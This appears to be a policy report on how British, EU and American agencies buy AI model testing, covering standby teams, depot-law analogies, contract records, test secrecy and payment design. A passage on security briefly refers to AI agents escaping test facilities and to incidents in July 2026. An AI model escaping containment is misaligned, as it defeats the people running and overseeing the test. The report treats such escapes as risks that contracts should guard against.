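Standby testers are people whom a government pays to be available when an urgent test arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a team costs £1 million a year. It pays for itself if:

yearly chance of an urgent test that nobody else can run × loss avoided by running it > £1 million

If the chance is 10%, the loss avoided must exceed £10 million. At 5% it must exceed £20 million, and at 25% only £4 million.

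The expected loss avoided is much smaller than the damage a dangerous model could do, because a test helps only if it finds something and someone acts on the finding. Suppose a model could cause £1 billion of damage, and the test has a 5% chance of finding a serious weakness that everyone else missed. If it finds one, there is a 40% chance that the developer or the government prevents the harm. The test then avoids an expected loss of £1 billion × 0.05 × 0.4 = £20 million. If there is a 10% chance each year that the test will be needed, the team is worth £2 million a year. If a private tester could run the same test two weeks later, the team would prevent only the harm done in those two weeks, and would probably not be worth its cost.

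Nobody can estimate these chances precisely. But to use the formula, the official has to name the emergency the team is for and check whether anyone else could handle it.

Standby testers can do other work in quiet months. If a team costs £1 million a year and does tests that would otherwise cost £600,000 to buy, keeping it on standby costs a net £400,000. With a 10% chance of needing the team in a given year, that is worth paying if the team would then prevent a loss of more than £4 million. The other work must be something the team can drop at once, such as building question sets or repeating an earlier private test. A calendar full of pre-release deadlines would leave it unable to respond.

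A government can instead pay a private tester a yearly fee to keep named people available to start within a few days. This may cost less than keeping its own testers on standby, because the private tester can use its people on other jobs in the meantime. But it might also sell the same people's time to several customers. If an alarming new model appeared, Britain, the EU and the United States would all want them at the same time, and the developer might too. The government should ask who else has a claim on them, and occasionally order a test without warning to see whether they turn up.

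Specialist testers also need computing, funding and access to models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independent evaluation requires freedom from undue influence, the ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to continue over time. They examined published records of twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. Similarly, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for an international exercise in 2025, but no published record shows it running the models.

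A standby team needs its computing and model access arranged beforehand. If the team relies on free credits from a developer, the developer can leave it unable to test by withdrawing them.

### American rules for keeping work in government

The US Defense Department has to reserve work for its own repair depots. Section 2464 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires it to keep a "core logistics capability" that the government owns and operates. The Secretary of Defense identifies the equipment the armed forces need for their war plans, then the skills needed to repair it, and then the core workload, which is the amount of work needed to maintain those skills. The depots must receive enough of this work to stay efficient and competent in peacetime, with room to expand in an emergency.

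The department cannot contract out core work unless the Secretary decides that national defence no longer requires the government to do it. Congress then has 30 days in session before that waiver takes effect.

For a long time nobody knew how large the core was. GAO told Congress in April 1994 that its size was central to the debate over the depots. Three years later, Warren (1997) testified for GAO in *Defense Depot Maintenance* that core requirements had "not yet been quantified". Officials responsible for three new aircraft were delaying decisions about who would maintain them, partly because the policy was unsettled. About half of the depots' capacity was excess, but that figure counted buildings and equipment and assumed that the depots could find more trained staff. An AI agency is likely to have the opposite problem, with plenty of computers but too few people who can use them to run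 a demanding test.

Since 2013 the law has required the department to report its core needs, in hours of labour, every two years. It must compare them with the work available and explain any shortfall. An AI agency could do the same in a one-page report.

Suppose officials decide that government must always be able to run cyber, biological and chemical tests. Each speciality needs two testers, so that one resignation does not end it, and each tester needs 600 hours of practical testing a year to stay competent. The core workload is:

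3 specialities × 2 testers × 600 hours = 3,600 hours

To use invented figures, if a demanding test takes 400 hours of testers' time, the agency should run nine a year itself, three in each speciality, and can buy the rest from private testers. If there are only five such tests that year, its testers have 1,600 hours to fill, which they could spend repeating private tests or testing downloadable models. An agency could find out how many hours its testers need by checking how well they detect known weaknesses after a quiet period.

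The list of core skills would also need frequent revision. The American law gives depots up to four years after a weapon system first becomes operational to develop the ability to repair it. Lord Tarassenko suggested that twelve months covers three generations of frontier models, and at that rate there would be twelve generations in four years.

Section 2466 of the U.S. Code, *Limitations on the performance of depot-level maintenance of materiel*, sets a much simpler rule. A military department may spend no more than 50% of its yearly depot maintenance money on contractors. People often call this the 50/50 statute (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The limit was 40% until 1997. Only the Secretary of Defense can waive the limit, for reasons of national security, and must tell Congress why.

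A spending limit is easy to state but does not protect particular skills. An AI agency that spent £1 million a year running its own chemistry question sets and £1 million on private cyber red-teaming would meet a 50% limit on private spending exactly, yet have nobody on its own staff who could test a model's cyber abilities. Whether an agency meets the limit also depends on what officials count. In 1994, when the limit was 40%, GAO calculated that private firms were receiving at least half of all depot maintenance funding, much more than the official reports indicated.

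An outside check is therefore useful, but Congress no longer requires the ones it once did. GAO had to review the yearly spending figures until 2006 and the core reports until 2023.

For AI testing, the core workload seems better than a 50% limit. An agency might keep easy tests in-house just to meet the limit, even if they cost more than a private tester would charge.

### Paying to keep a second private supplier

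The earlier example can also show what a second supplier is worth. Supplier A charges £80,000 a test and supplier B charges £90,000. If the agency reserves six of its 20 tests for B, it pays an extra 6 × £10,000 = £60,000. If B left the market and A raised its price to £100,000 the next year, the agency would pay an extra 20 × £20,000 = £400,000. Reserving the tests is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of this by at least:

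£60,000 ÷ £400,000 = 15 percentage points

It would be enough, for instance, to cut the chance from 25% to 10%. The answer changes with the circumstances:

| Situation | Loss if B leaves | Required cut in the chance that B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A's higher price lasts one year | £400,000 | 15 points |
| It lasts two years, because a new bidder takes that long to appear | £800,000 | 7.5 points |
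| It lasts one year, but a government team could do the tests for £90,000 each | £200,000 | 30 points |

In the last row, the government team limits A's price to £90,000. This reduces the need to pay for a second supplier, but only for as many tests as the team has time to do.

The official should also check whether six tests, which would bring in £540,000, would keep B's team together. If each test uses £20,000 of computing and each specialist costs B £130,000 a year, that pays for three specialists. If a cyber test needs four specialists, the agency will have spent £60,000 and may still lose its second supplier.

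Splitting a contract can let suppliers raise prices, as James Anton and Dennis Yao explain in *Coordination in Split Award Auctions* (1992). In their model, two suppliers each bid one price for the whole job and another for a share of it, and the buyer chooses the cheapest option. Because the price of a split is the sum of the two share bids, either supplier can prevent a split by asking too much for its share. A split therefore happens only if both suppliers make it attractive to the buyer, and they can end up coordinating their bids without speaking to each other.

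Suppose two equally good suppliers would each spend £1.6 million to run all 20 tests, or £700,000 to run ten, because they could run ten without hiring anyone. If the agency always gives all the work to the lowest bidder, they undercut each other until the price is about £1.6 million. If it allows a split, each can ask £1.8 million for all the tests and £900,000 for half. Neither has a reason to bid lower for the whole job, because winning it at just under £1.8 million would bring a profit of just under £200,000, and half the work at £900,000 already brings £200,000. The agency pays £200,000 more than it would pay a single winner, even though the suppliers together spend £200,000 less on the work.

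Announcing a guaranteed share makes the reserve more expensive. If B knows it will get six tests at any price, it might ask £120,000 for each. The reserve would then cost £240,000, and to be worth that it would have to lower the chance that B exits by 60 percentage points.

The agency has several defences. It can fix the price of the reserved tests at £90,000 and let any tester except A compete for them on quality. It can leave the size of the second share open until it has seen the bids, and keep the right to give everything to one supplier.

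Quality also has to count in the main contract. A Lords committee wanted forensic procurement to balance "price, quality and market sustainability", as Lord Mair told the House (Parallel Parliament's *Forensic Science and the Criminal Justice System (S&T Committee Report)*). A general questionnaire makes this hard. Pearse described a recent £40 million police tender with twelve categories of work and 18 questions, none of which let bidders explain what they could do in a particular speciality. He said this left price as the only basis for choosing in forensic ecology, a small and complex field. An AI testing tender could have a similar result if it used the same questions for chemistry question sets and biological red-teaming.

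### Dstl, QinetiQ and a 25-year guarantee

Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much longer guarantee after it split its research agency in July 2001. The smaller part stayed in government as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does sensitive research and gives the ministry advice independent of its suppliers. Roughly three-quarters of the agency became QinetiQ, a company the government later sold in stages. The ministry still needed the test ranges QinetiQ ran, so in 2003 it signed a 25-year contract with the company for testing and evaluation, worth up to £5.6 billion and divided into five-year terms.

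The division kept scientists in government who could judge a contractor's work. It also gave QinetiQ a steady income to maintain ranges that no firm would keep open for occasional orders. In return, the ministry accepted long dependence on one supplier and has little competition to help it negotiate each new term.

A promise this long suits a missile range, which stays useful for decades and would be very expensive to duplicate. It would be a mistake to make one to AI testers, whose methods may be out of date within a year. The closest AI equivalent to a range is probably an isolated computing facility for agent tests. An agency could promise to use the facility for several years but hire its testers on much shorter contracts. If the government owned the facility, it could also change testers without losing the facility.

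### How many AI testers there are to share

Stein and colleagues based their estimate of hundreds of public employees partly on comparisons with nuclear safety and the life sciences. They note that the size of the AI industry may be a poor guide to the demand for audits. Their estimate also covers audits of developers' governance and security, so a body that only tests models may need fewer people.

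Even so, the estimate is useful for comparing budgets. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, as assumed earlier, 200 would cost $50 million a year, excluding computing. That is five times the American testing center's budget. If a British specialist costs £150,000 a year including overheads, 200 would cost £30 million a year, a little under half of the AI Security Institute's budget. Britain could afford a team of this size if it could find the people.

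Government pay makes it difficult to keep specialist testers. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but well below what leading developers offer experienced researchers. The institute can also offer early access to many companies' models and work on classified threats, which will attract some people. But an agency should expect to lose others after a few years, and should train replacements before they go.

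Hiring can also move a shortage from one place to another. If a government recruits two people from a private tester's five-person biology team, its own team improves, but the private one may close. An official who counts only government posts would miss that loss. It would be better to count the people in any organisation who could lead a demanding test in each speciality, and to record their clearances and current commitments.

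The National Audit Office drew up a similar list for forensics, which included capacity by type of work, each supplier's market share, funding for research, and the number of qualified specialists. The Home Office had partial data on the first two and none on the others.

Demand for private AI testers is growing quickly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes several new American laws. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit. Connecticut has created a pilot programme for up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and California will designate IVOs but does not require developers to use them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, and Anthropic then partnered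 with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

In the short run, these customers will compete with governments for the same few people. Kalkar and colleagues report that outside evaluators already lack money, staff and information, and that developers sometimes give them very little time. Some of these researchers work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from more funding. Over several years, though, steady demand should bring in new testers, and some suppliers will then survive without government guarantees.

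Stein and colleagues advise private testers to concentrate on one or two subfields. Specializing probably makes them better at their work, but it also means that a market with ten firms may have only one that can run a biological uplift study. Forensics had the same weakness. The group of skills that includes fibres, glass and gunshot residue brings in about 4% of revenue at Eurofins's British laboratories, so a commercial laboratory has little reason to maintain all of them.

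An AI agency should therefore spend its reserve on difficult tests that it seldom orders and would struggle to replace. Standard question sets rarely need a reserve, because several firms could start producing them again within months.

### Guarantees that expire

A tester with guaranteed work has less reason to improve. The agency can restore some of the pressure of competitive bidding by making each guarantee short and renewing it only if the tester shows that its work is still good.

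One way to check is to run the trial described earlier, on an older model with known weaknesses. Suppose there are 10 weaknesses and a tester must find six to keep its share. If the chances of finding each weakness are independent, a good tester with a 70% chance per weakness will pass about 85% of the time, and a mediocre tester with a 50% chance will pass about 38% of the time. With 20 weaknesses and a pass mark of 12, the pass rates are about 89% and 25%. Even the longer trial will sometimes give the wrong answer, so the agency should also review the tester's records from real work before ending a guarantee.

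Government teams should take the same trial. In forensics, private firms had to gain accreditation before they could sell through the national framework, while many police laboratories did the same kind of work without accreditation. If a government team fails, the agency cannot give private testers the tests that must stay in government. It can change the team's leadership, hire a cleared specialist or borrow people from an allied institute, and set a date for another trial.

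A private supplier that fails should lose its reserved tests, but with enough notice for the agency to find a replacement. Six months might be reasonable if clearances take that long. A guarantee should also end when the supplier no longer needs it. If B has enough other customers to keep its cyber team busy, the agency can put all 20 tests out to tender again and save the £60,000.

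## What governments have bought and what the contracts should say

Governments have seldom bought AI tests on terms that would keep a specialist team together. Britain's AI Security Institute has used contracts as short as eight weeks, and the American testing center has approved suppliers without promising them any orders. The European Commission has offered more stability, with three-year contracts. Official notices usually record the task, the winner and the price, but almost nothing about the quality of the work.

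### Contracts for the British institute

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department, signs the institute's contracts. DSIT places many orders through RM6200, a government list of approved AI suppliers. Officials using such a list can hold a small competition or buy directly from one supplier. The table covers 13 contracts for tests and closely related work.

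| Awarded | Task | Supplier | Value | Length | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Biology tests for models with software tools | FutureHouse | £235,084 | 8 weeks | Direct award |
| March 2024 | Red-teaming by human experts | Turing Innovations | £160,750 | Not stated | Direct award |
| July 2024 | Automated biology and chemistry tests | Deloitte | £400,000 | Not stated | Approved list, 4 bids |
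| October 2024 | Survey of developers' safeguards | Faculty | £298,630 | 20 weeks | Approved list, bids not stated |
| October 2024 | Running a fund for outside evaluations | Smarter Society | £2.3 million | 23 weeks | Approved list, bids not stated |
| December 2024 | Building cyber tests | Rethink Priorities | £545,000 | 10 months | Approved list, bids not stated |
| February 2025 | Chemistry and biology tests | Deloitte | £950,000 | 12 months, plus a possible 6 | Open tender, 3 bids |
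| July 2025 | Partner for cyber and autonomy research and tests | Rethink Priorities UK | £5 million | Not stated | Approved list, 18 bids |
| August 2025 | Participants for human studies | Prolific | £5 million | Not stated | Approved list, 2 bids |
| October 2025 | Review of the institute's risk assessment methods | SaferAI | £63,543 | Not stated | Direct award |
| December 2025 | Methods for monitoring AI risks to infrastructure | RAND Europe | £348,959 | 6 months | Approved list, bids not stated |
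| January 2026 | Centre for AI Measurement | National Physical Laboratory | £10.5 million | 4 years | Direct award |
| June 2026 | Security and programme support | Avella Security | Not stated | "Short-term" | Direct award |

The red-teaming supplier, Turing Innovations, is the commercial arm of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024) justifies the direct award by stating that, for technical reasons, nobody else could supply the service. A later change to the contract raised its value above the threshold for a notice on the main national service. DSIT (2024) gave the same justification for buying biology tests from FutureHouse, an American research organisation, under a contract that ran from 5 February to 1 April (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The AI Safety Institute (2024) also bought 12 weeks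 of cyber evaluation and safeguards advice that winter for £293,151, again without competition. The institute was only a few months old and probably needed help faster than a tender would have allowed.

Cyber contracts became much larger and more competitive. DSIT first paid Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to build tests of the separate skills a model would need to carry out a cyber attack (DSIT, 2025). It later sought a partner to research and evaluate both cyber and autonomous capabilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids for that contract, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. Officials initially estimated its value at £2.5 million, half the final figure, and did not explain the difference.

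They gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. Under a common scoring formula, the cheapest bidder gets all 20 points for price and a bidder charging twice as much gets 10. The second bidder can make up the difference by scoring about 14 percentage points higher on quality. These weights would let DSIT choose a much more expensive tester that was only moderately better, which seems reasonable for difficult tests.

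DSIT wanted the fund to "massively increase" the number of evaluations available to the institute and hired Smarter Society to administer the money (DSIT, 2025). Smarter Society had 23 weeks to find people to write the tests and get the tests finished. The published total does not separate the administrator's fees from the money that reached the test writers.

Prolific recruits and pays study participants and provides a platform for contacting them. DSIT (2025) planned about 20 human uplift studies, each with an average of 200 people taking part for four hours. Those studies would take about 16,000 hours of participants' time, not counting another 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people. The institute can buy this recruitment without letting the supplier design the studies or judge the results.

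The institute also kept control of the design of its chemistry and biology tests. According to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), Deloitte would write questions and marking schemes and supply expert human scores, following the institute's detailed guidance. Deloitte expected to subcontract 9% of the work, about £85,500, for laboratory studies. It had already won a contract for automated tests, recorded in DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024).

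Neither of the two direct awards of 2026 most important to the institute's field is for testing a particular model. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) covers a programme to create testing tools, do research on evaluation and help companies that check AI products. The supplier is Britain's national measurement laboratory, which the government owns, so this was hardly a purchase from the private market. DSIT (2026) awarded the Avella contract because work inside the institute needed "immediate continuity".

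### The £19.5 million framework

In January 2025 the institute proposed its own framework agreement, which could have replaced much of this separate buying. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) estimated spending of £19.5 million over three years on evaluations, red-teaming, human studies and research. The subjects included chemistry, cyber misuse, persuasion and autonomous systems. DSIT invited suppliers to a meeting in February and expected to publish the tender on 1 May.

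No public tender for the framework appears to have followed. DSIT had warned suppliers that it did not have to hold one, and that summer it bought the cyber partnership and the Prolific service through the existing RM6200 list. The institute continued to meet suppliers, and advertised an *AISI Industry Day* under its newer name, the AI Security Institute. It would be a mistake to count the £19.5 million as spending or add it to the later contracts, because some of those may have covered work originally meant for the framework.

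The institute also gives grants. DSIT (2025) offered between £50,000 and £200,000 to each successful applicant to its Challenge Fund.

### The European Commission's six lots

The Commission sought most of its outside help through a single tender, divided into six lots that different suppliers could win. Five lots cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. The sixth is for software, cloud computing support and methods for testing AI agents. The tender was worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

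The European Commission's notice for this tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires suppliers on the five risk lots to do much more than deliver finished tests. They must hold workshops on how each harm could happen, set thresholds for concern, adapt existing public tests and write a standard reporting template. They must also build new tests that remain private to the Commission, brief it regularly on new developments, and carry out red-teaming or uplift studies on demand. The notice contains no award criteria, so it doesn't show how heavily the Commission weighed price against quality.

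Two winning groups have described their contracts. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) announced a three-year contract on weapons risks. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, leads a group with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which models AI risks. Three more organisations are subcontractors. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

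The consultancy Technopolis leads the work on social harms, with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit and others. The work runs from January 2026 to late 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The January start gave suppliers about seven months to prepare before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

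The budget is modest for so much work. If the Commission divided it equally, each lot would receive about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year, enough for a consortium to employ perhaps three full-time specialists. Six organisations share the weapons lot, so the partners will probably have to combine this contract with other work.

### American contracts and unpaid agreements

The American center uses basic ordering agreements for its main purchase of chemical and biological tests. These set general terms with a supplier but do not require the government to order anything. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) lists five winners: Battelle, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. The agreements had a $3 million ceiling and a one-year term starting in August 2025, which the government could extend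 by a year up to four times.

The competition was open to any qualified firm, and NIST wanted suppliers who could develop tests as the need arose. According to NIST, officials published the solicitation on 2 April 2025 and amended it four times, including changes to the description of the work. SecureBio received its agreement on 14 August and its first order on 17 October. That order was worth $331,800, according to Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA*. It would pay for about 16 months of one American specialist's time at the $250,000 a year assumed earlier.

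NIST bought cyber test tasks from Analygence under an existing agreement for security services. The contracts database HigherGov lists a maximum value of $2.1 million for the year starting in September 2025, and two bids in a competition reserved for small businesses. NIST pays Analygence by the hour.

Two other notices were only market research and did not commit the government to buy anything. NIST's *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025) asked who could write and label test data, analyse records of AI agents' work and translate tests between about 20 languages. In 2026, NIST sought companies that could quickly host newly released downloadable models. Hansen's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews* reports that officials expected a formal competition later that year.

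The center also gets help without paying for it. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software lets organisations run a test together without showing each other their data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes methods for cases where the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. Under American law, an agency can contribute staff and facilities to such an agreement but cannot give its partner money. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reports that the center also uses guest researchers and works with non-profits. Its chemistry partnership with Scale also gave it a test from a private developer.

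These arrangements suit an agency with a budget of $10 million a year. But an unpaid partner chooses its own priorities, and the agency can do little if the work is late.

### Which work gets a real contest

Most of these purchases are for test materials, such as questions, tasks, marking schemes and human scores. Governments have hired far fewer outsiders to run tests on unreleased models. This largely fits the division that Thurnherr and colleagues propose, in which outside groups write many of the unclassified tests. It may also reflect how hard it is to get developers to give contractors access.

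DSIT awarded six of 14 British contracts directly, counting the 12-week cyber advice contract. Four others certainly had more than one bidder. The remaining four came from the approved list, and the label on their notices covers both competitions and direct purchases. Treating all four as competitive would bring the number of competitive contracts to eight, twice as many as can be confirmed from the notices.

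The balance is different when measured by value. One contract with the government's own measurement laboratory accounts for £10.5 million of the £11.3 million in direct awards with a published value. Without that contract, direct awards make up about 5% of the remaining £15.6 million, and contracts with at least two known bidders make up nearly three-quarters. DSIT generally used competitions for its larger purchases from the private market.

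Eighteen suppliers wanted the cyber partnership, but only two bid to supply study participants. Only two bid for the American cyber contract, even though it was worth up to $2.1 million for a year's work. The earlier auction example suggests that a government's own ability to do the work matters most when there are few bidders.

The approved list can save time. DSIT chose an administrator for the fund 12 days after bids closed, and chose RAND Europe after 14 days (DSIT, 2026). The open tender for chemistry and biology tests took almost six months from publication to contract. But the first cyber order took more than three months after bids closed, so approving suppliers in advance does not guarantee speed. None of these routes could reliably provide a tester within the American framework's 30 days unless officials had completed the paperwork before a model arrived.

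Some of the notices were filled in too carelessly to support precise conclusions. DSIT titled one "5000000" and another "Justification", and classified the cyber test-building contract under surveillance systems. Anyone searching for AI contracts by name could easily miss them. The award notice for the open chemistry and biology tender lists price as the only criterion, but officials had told bidders in DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) that price was not the only one, so the entry doesn't show that the cheapest tester won.

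DSIT also published some award notices very late. The notice for the evaluation fund appeared almost a year after the award, and the one for the contract to build cyber tests appeared two days after that contract was due to end. Other suppliers could not have used either notice to plan a competing bid.

### Short contracts and the suppliers' other customers

The safeguards and evaluation fund contracts both ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the British government's financial year. FutureHouse's contract had ended one day after the previous financial year did. These dates may have been set by annual budgets more than by how long the work needed.

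A firm cannot sensibly hire a permanent specialist for a 20-week contract. It can use its existing staff, which favours large consultancies, or pay subcontractors. If it can do neither, it may not bid. But short contracts let an agency leave a poor supplier quickly and change direction as models improve. An agency could keep most of that flexibility by offering a two-year contract that it can end at six-month intervals, provided it paid for a reasonable notice period.

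SecureBio's stability seems to come instead from philanthropy and from licensing its tests to developers. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that the organisation tripled its AI staff in 2025. They say a multi-year grant from the funder Coefficient Giving helped it plan further ahead and hire more people, and they describe licensing its tests to several frontier developers as a more durable way to support the work. They also mention the American and European contracts. Governments are buying from a team that philanthropists and developers help to sustain, and either group could change its priorities.

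The same few organisations appear repeatedly. SecureBio works for the United States and the EU. SaferAI belongs to the EU's weapons group and, according to DSIT (2025), reviewed the British institute's risk methods. Separate Deloitte companies supply Britain and the United States. The institute wanted its purchases to stimulate a wider market, according to DSIT's *AI Strategic Business Partner*. The 18 bids for the cyber partnership are encouraging, but governments still seem to depend on a few organisations for biology.

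### Planned money and committed money

Newspapers and suppliers often quote the largest figure in a notice. Officials should distinguish between the amount a government planned to spend, the value of the contract it signed, the amount it legally committed to particular work, and the amount it paid.

| Purchase | Planned amount or ceiling | Amount awarded or committed |
|---|---|---|
| British framework | £19.5 million | No known award |
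| British fund for outside evaluations | Up to £5.3 million | £2.3 million awarded |
| British safeguards survey | Up to £900,000 | £298,630 awarded |
| British cyber and autonomy partner | £2.5 million at first | £5 million awarded |
| SecureBio's American agreement | $3 million | $331,800 committed |
| Analygence's American contract | $2.1 million | $813,700 committed |
| EU tender | €9.08 million | Values by lot not in the tender notice |

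The amounts for the fund and the safeguards survey come from DSIT and DSIT (2024). In both cases the award was less than half of the upper limit. Analygence's figure dates from about a quarter of the way through its year, so more money may have followed. None of the figures in the table shows what was actually paid.

Spending ceilings can be counted more than once when several suppliers share an agreement. NIST stated a total of $3 million for its five chemical and biological suppliers, and SecureBio's own agreement lists the same amount as its ceiling. Adding five such ceilings would give $15 million, probably five times the real limit.

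### Changing the work when the model changes

Few of the terms in these contracts are public. In a December 2024 order form with Faculty (Contracts Finder, 2024), officials redacted even the name of the service. Recommendations for AI testing contracts therefore have to rely on fragments of other contracts, procurement failures elsewhere, and the nature of the tests. The prices and limits suggested below are illustrative.

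A red-teaming contract for one model can go out of date before the work ends. If the developer supplies a new version, a tester with a fixed specification may finish testing the old one, because that is what the contract pays for. Or it may agree to switch but charge a high price, knowing that no rival could take over in time. The red-teaming contract with Turing Innovations grew after the award, although its notice gives no reason.

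The government can agree the price of likely changes in advance. For an £80,000 test, the contract might allow £15,000 for repeating the automated parts on a new model version and £6,000 for each extra week of expert work. It should identify the model version to be tested, let the government substitute another, and cap the total cost of changes. Changes are also generally easier to make under procurement law if the original contract clearly allowed them.

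A testing contract's scope may be too rigid if the final report covers a version the developer has already replaced, or if change requests use up the whole allowance in the first few weeks. If the scope is very loose, the tester can move its hours to easier tasks. Officials can spot this by comparing the hours spent on each task with the original plan.

### Ownership and secrecy of the questions

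A government that owns a test can decide who may use or sell the questions, but ownership doesn't keep them secret. Secrecy depends on who has seen the questions, and the supplier's employees still remember what they wrote after it transfers the copyright.

The EU will use both private and shared tests. SecureBio (2026) plans to adapt established tests for the Commission, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and to write new ones. Developers already cite SecureBio's tests in reports on their own models. A shared test helps compare models over time, but a developer can run it beforehand and may train its model, even unintentionally, on similar questions. A government should therefore base a decision to restrict a model mainly on questions the developer has not seen.

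Exclusive tests cost governments more than shared ones. Suppose a supplier spends £300,000 writing a test and expects to license it to two other customers for £80,000 each. It could break even by charging the government £140,000 for shared use, but would have to charge £300,000 for exclusive use, so keeping the test secret would cost the government an extra £160,000. The government could reduce that cost by buying exclusive rights to only the questions and letting the supplier reuse its software and methods. The contract should also forbid the supplier from selling lightly reworded versions of the questions.

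To detect a leak, the agency can hold back some new questions that human experts find as hard as the old ones. If a model answers 80% of 200 old questions correctly but only 62% of 100 new ones, the 18-point gap is more than three times its standard error of about 5.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Giving each supplier a slightly different copy of the test may also let the agency trace where a leaked question came from.

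### Security beyond a certificate

Under the proposed framework, DSIT would have required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate and follow a security plan, because they would handle sensitive official material. Cyber Essentials gives a supplier's computers basic protection against common internet threats, but it is not designed to stop a capable AI agent from escaping them. After the incidents of July 2026, a contract for agent tests should specify the isolated facility, who can stop a run, and how soon the supplier must report an escape.

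Security can also fail after a test. A supplier might leave red-teaming transcripts in an ordinary cloud account or send them to another AI company's model for grading. When NIST sought companies to host models, it wanted assurance that the host would not retain data from its tests. Every contract should include a similar rule, set a date for deleting the data, and give officials the right to inspect the logs.

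Subcontractors must accept the same terms. This matters for the EU's weapons group, which has three subcontractors, and for Deloitte's laboratory work. An agency should worry if the access logs include a name that is not on the approved list, or if the supplier needs several days to say where the transcripts are.

### Testers who also work for developers

Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio supplied data and lists of dangerous biological topics that went directly into the design of several frontier models. If a government hired SecureBio to test one of those models for biological risks, SecureBio would partly be checking its own work, but its experience could also help it find weaknesses that another tester would miss. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would probably leave too few biology testers, so the contract has to manage the conflict of interest.

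A British legal services contract for the institute, Contracts Finder's *Framework Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Call-Off Schedules)*, requires the two sides to agree how to handle conflicts for each task, including confidential information that could create a conflict later. An AI contract could follow this approach by requiring the supplier, before every order, to declare its income from the model's developer over the past two years and any work it is negotiating. It could also bar anyone who helped to build a model's safeguards from judging them, while allowing them to advise the testers.

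If the supplier declares its clients only at the start of a three-year contract, the agency won't learn about new ones. The agency can check for bias by repeating a sample of the supplier's tests. If its staff find about as many weaknesses as the supplier did in most models, but many more in models made by the supplier's clients, officials should investigate. A few repeated tests would not prove bias, because models also differ in how hard they are to test.

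### Who may publish

Suppliers, developers and governments want to publish different things. A university group may need to publish a paper on its work. The developer may insist on secrecy until it releases its model. Officials may want to hide details that would help an attacker, or a result that embarrasses them.

Without a clear rule, the government can block publication by not replying. The contract might give it 60 days to object, require a written reason for any objection, and let the supplier publish if none arrives. Dangerous details would stay secret for longer. If the supplier publishes favourable results from a study, it should also publish the unfavourable ones. It should not release test questions that the government still uses.

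One compromise is to publish the method, the overall score and perhaps a tenth of the questions, so that outsiders can judge the test's quality without seeing most of the questions. Officials can detect abuse of the rule by keeping a list of publication requests. They should ask for an explanation when a delay ends just after a developer's product launch, or when a supplier asks to publish only flattering results.

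### Paying for effort or for findings

Under an hourly contract like Analygence's, a tester can follow an unexpected lead and be paid for the time, but it can also bill many hours without learning much. Officials should compare the invoices with the dated records of each run and ask for an explanation if, for example, a tester billed 100 hours of red-teaming but saved only a few short transcripts.

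Paying testers only for findings creates a different problem, because it discourages them from testing safer models. Suppose a thorough red-teaming job costs a tester £60,000 and the government pays £20,000 for each serious weakness found. The tester must find three to break even. It will want to test a model where it expects to find five and avoid a safer one where it expects to find one, even though the government needs reliable results for both.

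A contract could pay a fixed £60,000 for an agreed amount of testing, plus a bonus of £5,000 for each different serious weakness that government staff can reproduce, with bonuses capped at £20,000. Near-identical findings would suggest that the tester was splitting one weakness into several to collect more bonuses. If the tester regularly reported exactly four weaknesses, the cap would probably be too low.

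Contracts should not offer this bonus for tests of dangerous abilities. Testers have a reason to exaggerate if they are paid more for finding danger, and to test badly if they are paid more for a reassuring answer. Contracts should instead pay them for completing the agreed runs, trying an agreed range of ways to improve the model's performance, and handing over all the records.

For test writing, the government can pay for each task it accepts. In its market research on datasets, NIST planned to make translators report how often they agreed with each other and how accurate they were in an audit. An expert who did not write a cyber task could check that it is solvable, measure how long it takes, and look for shortcuts that would give a model an undeserved high score. If reviewers pass most tasks on the first day without comments, their review was probably superficial.

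The published targets for the Centre for AI Measurement include at least three research outputs a year. The laboratory could meet that target with three minor papers, so DSIT will need to judge whether anyone uses the centre's tools.

### Handing the work to government staff

A government call-off contract published on Contracts Finder requires the supplier to return all necessary documents when it leaves. This is a minimum, because government staff may still be unable to run a complicated test if the supplier's engineers know settings that nobody wrote down.

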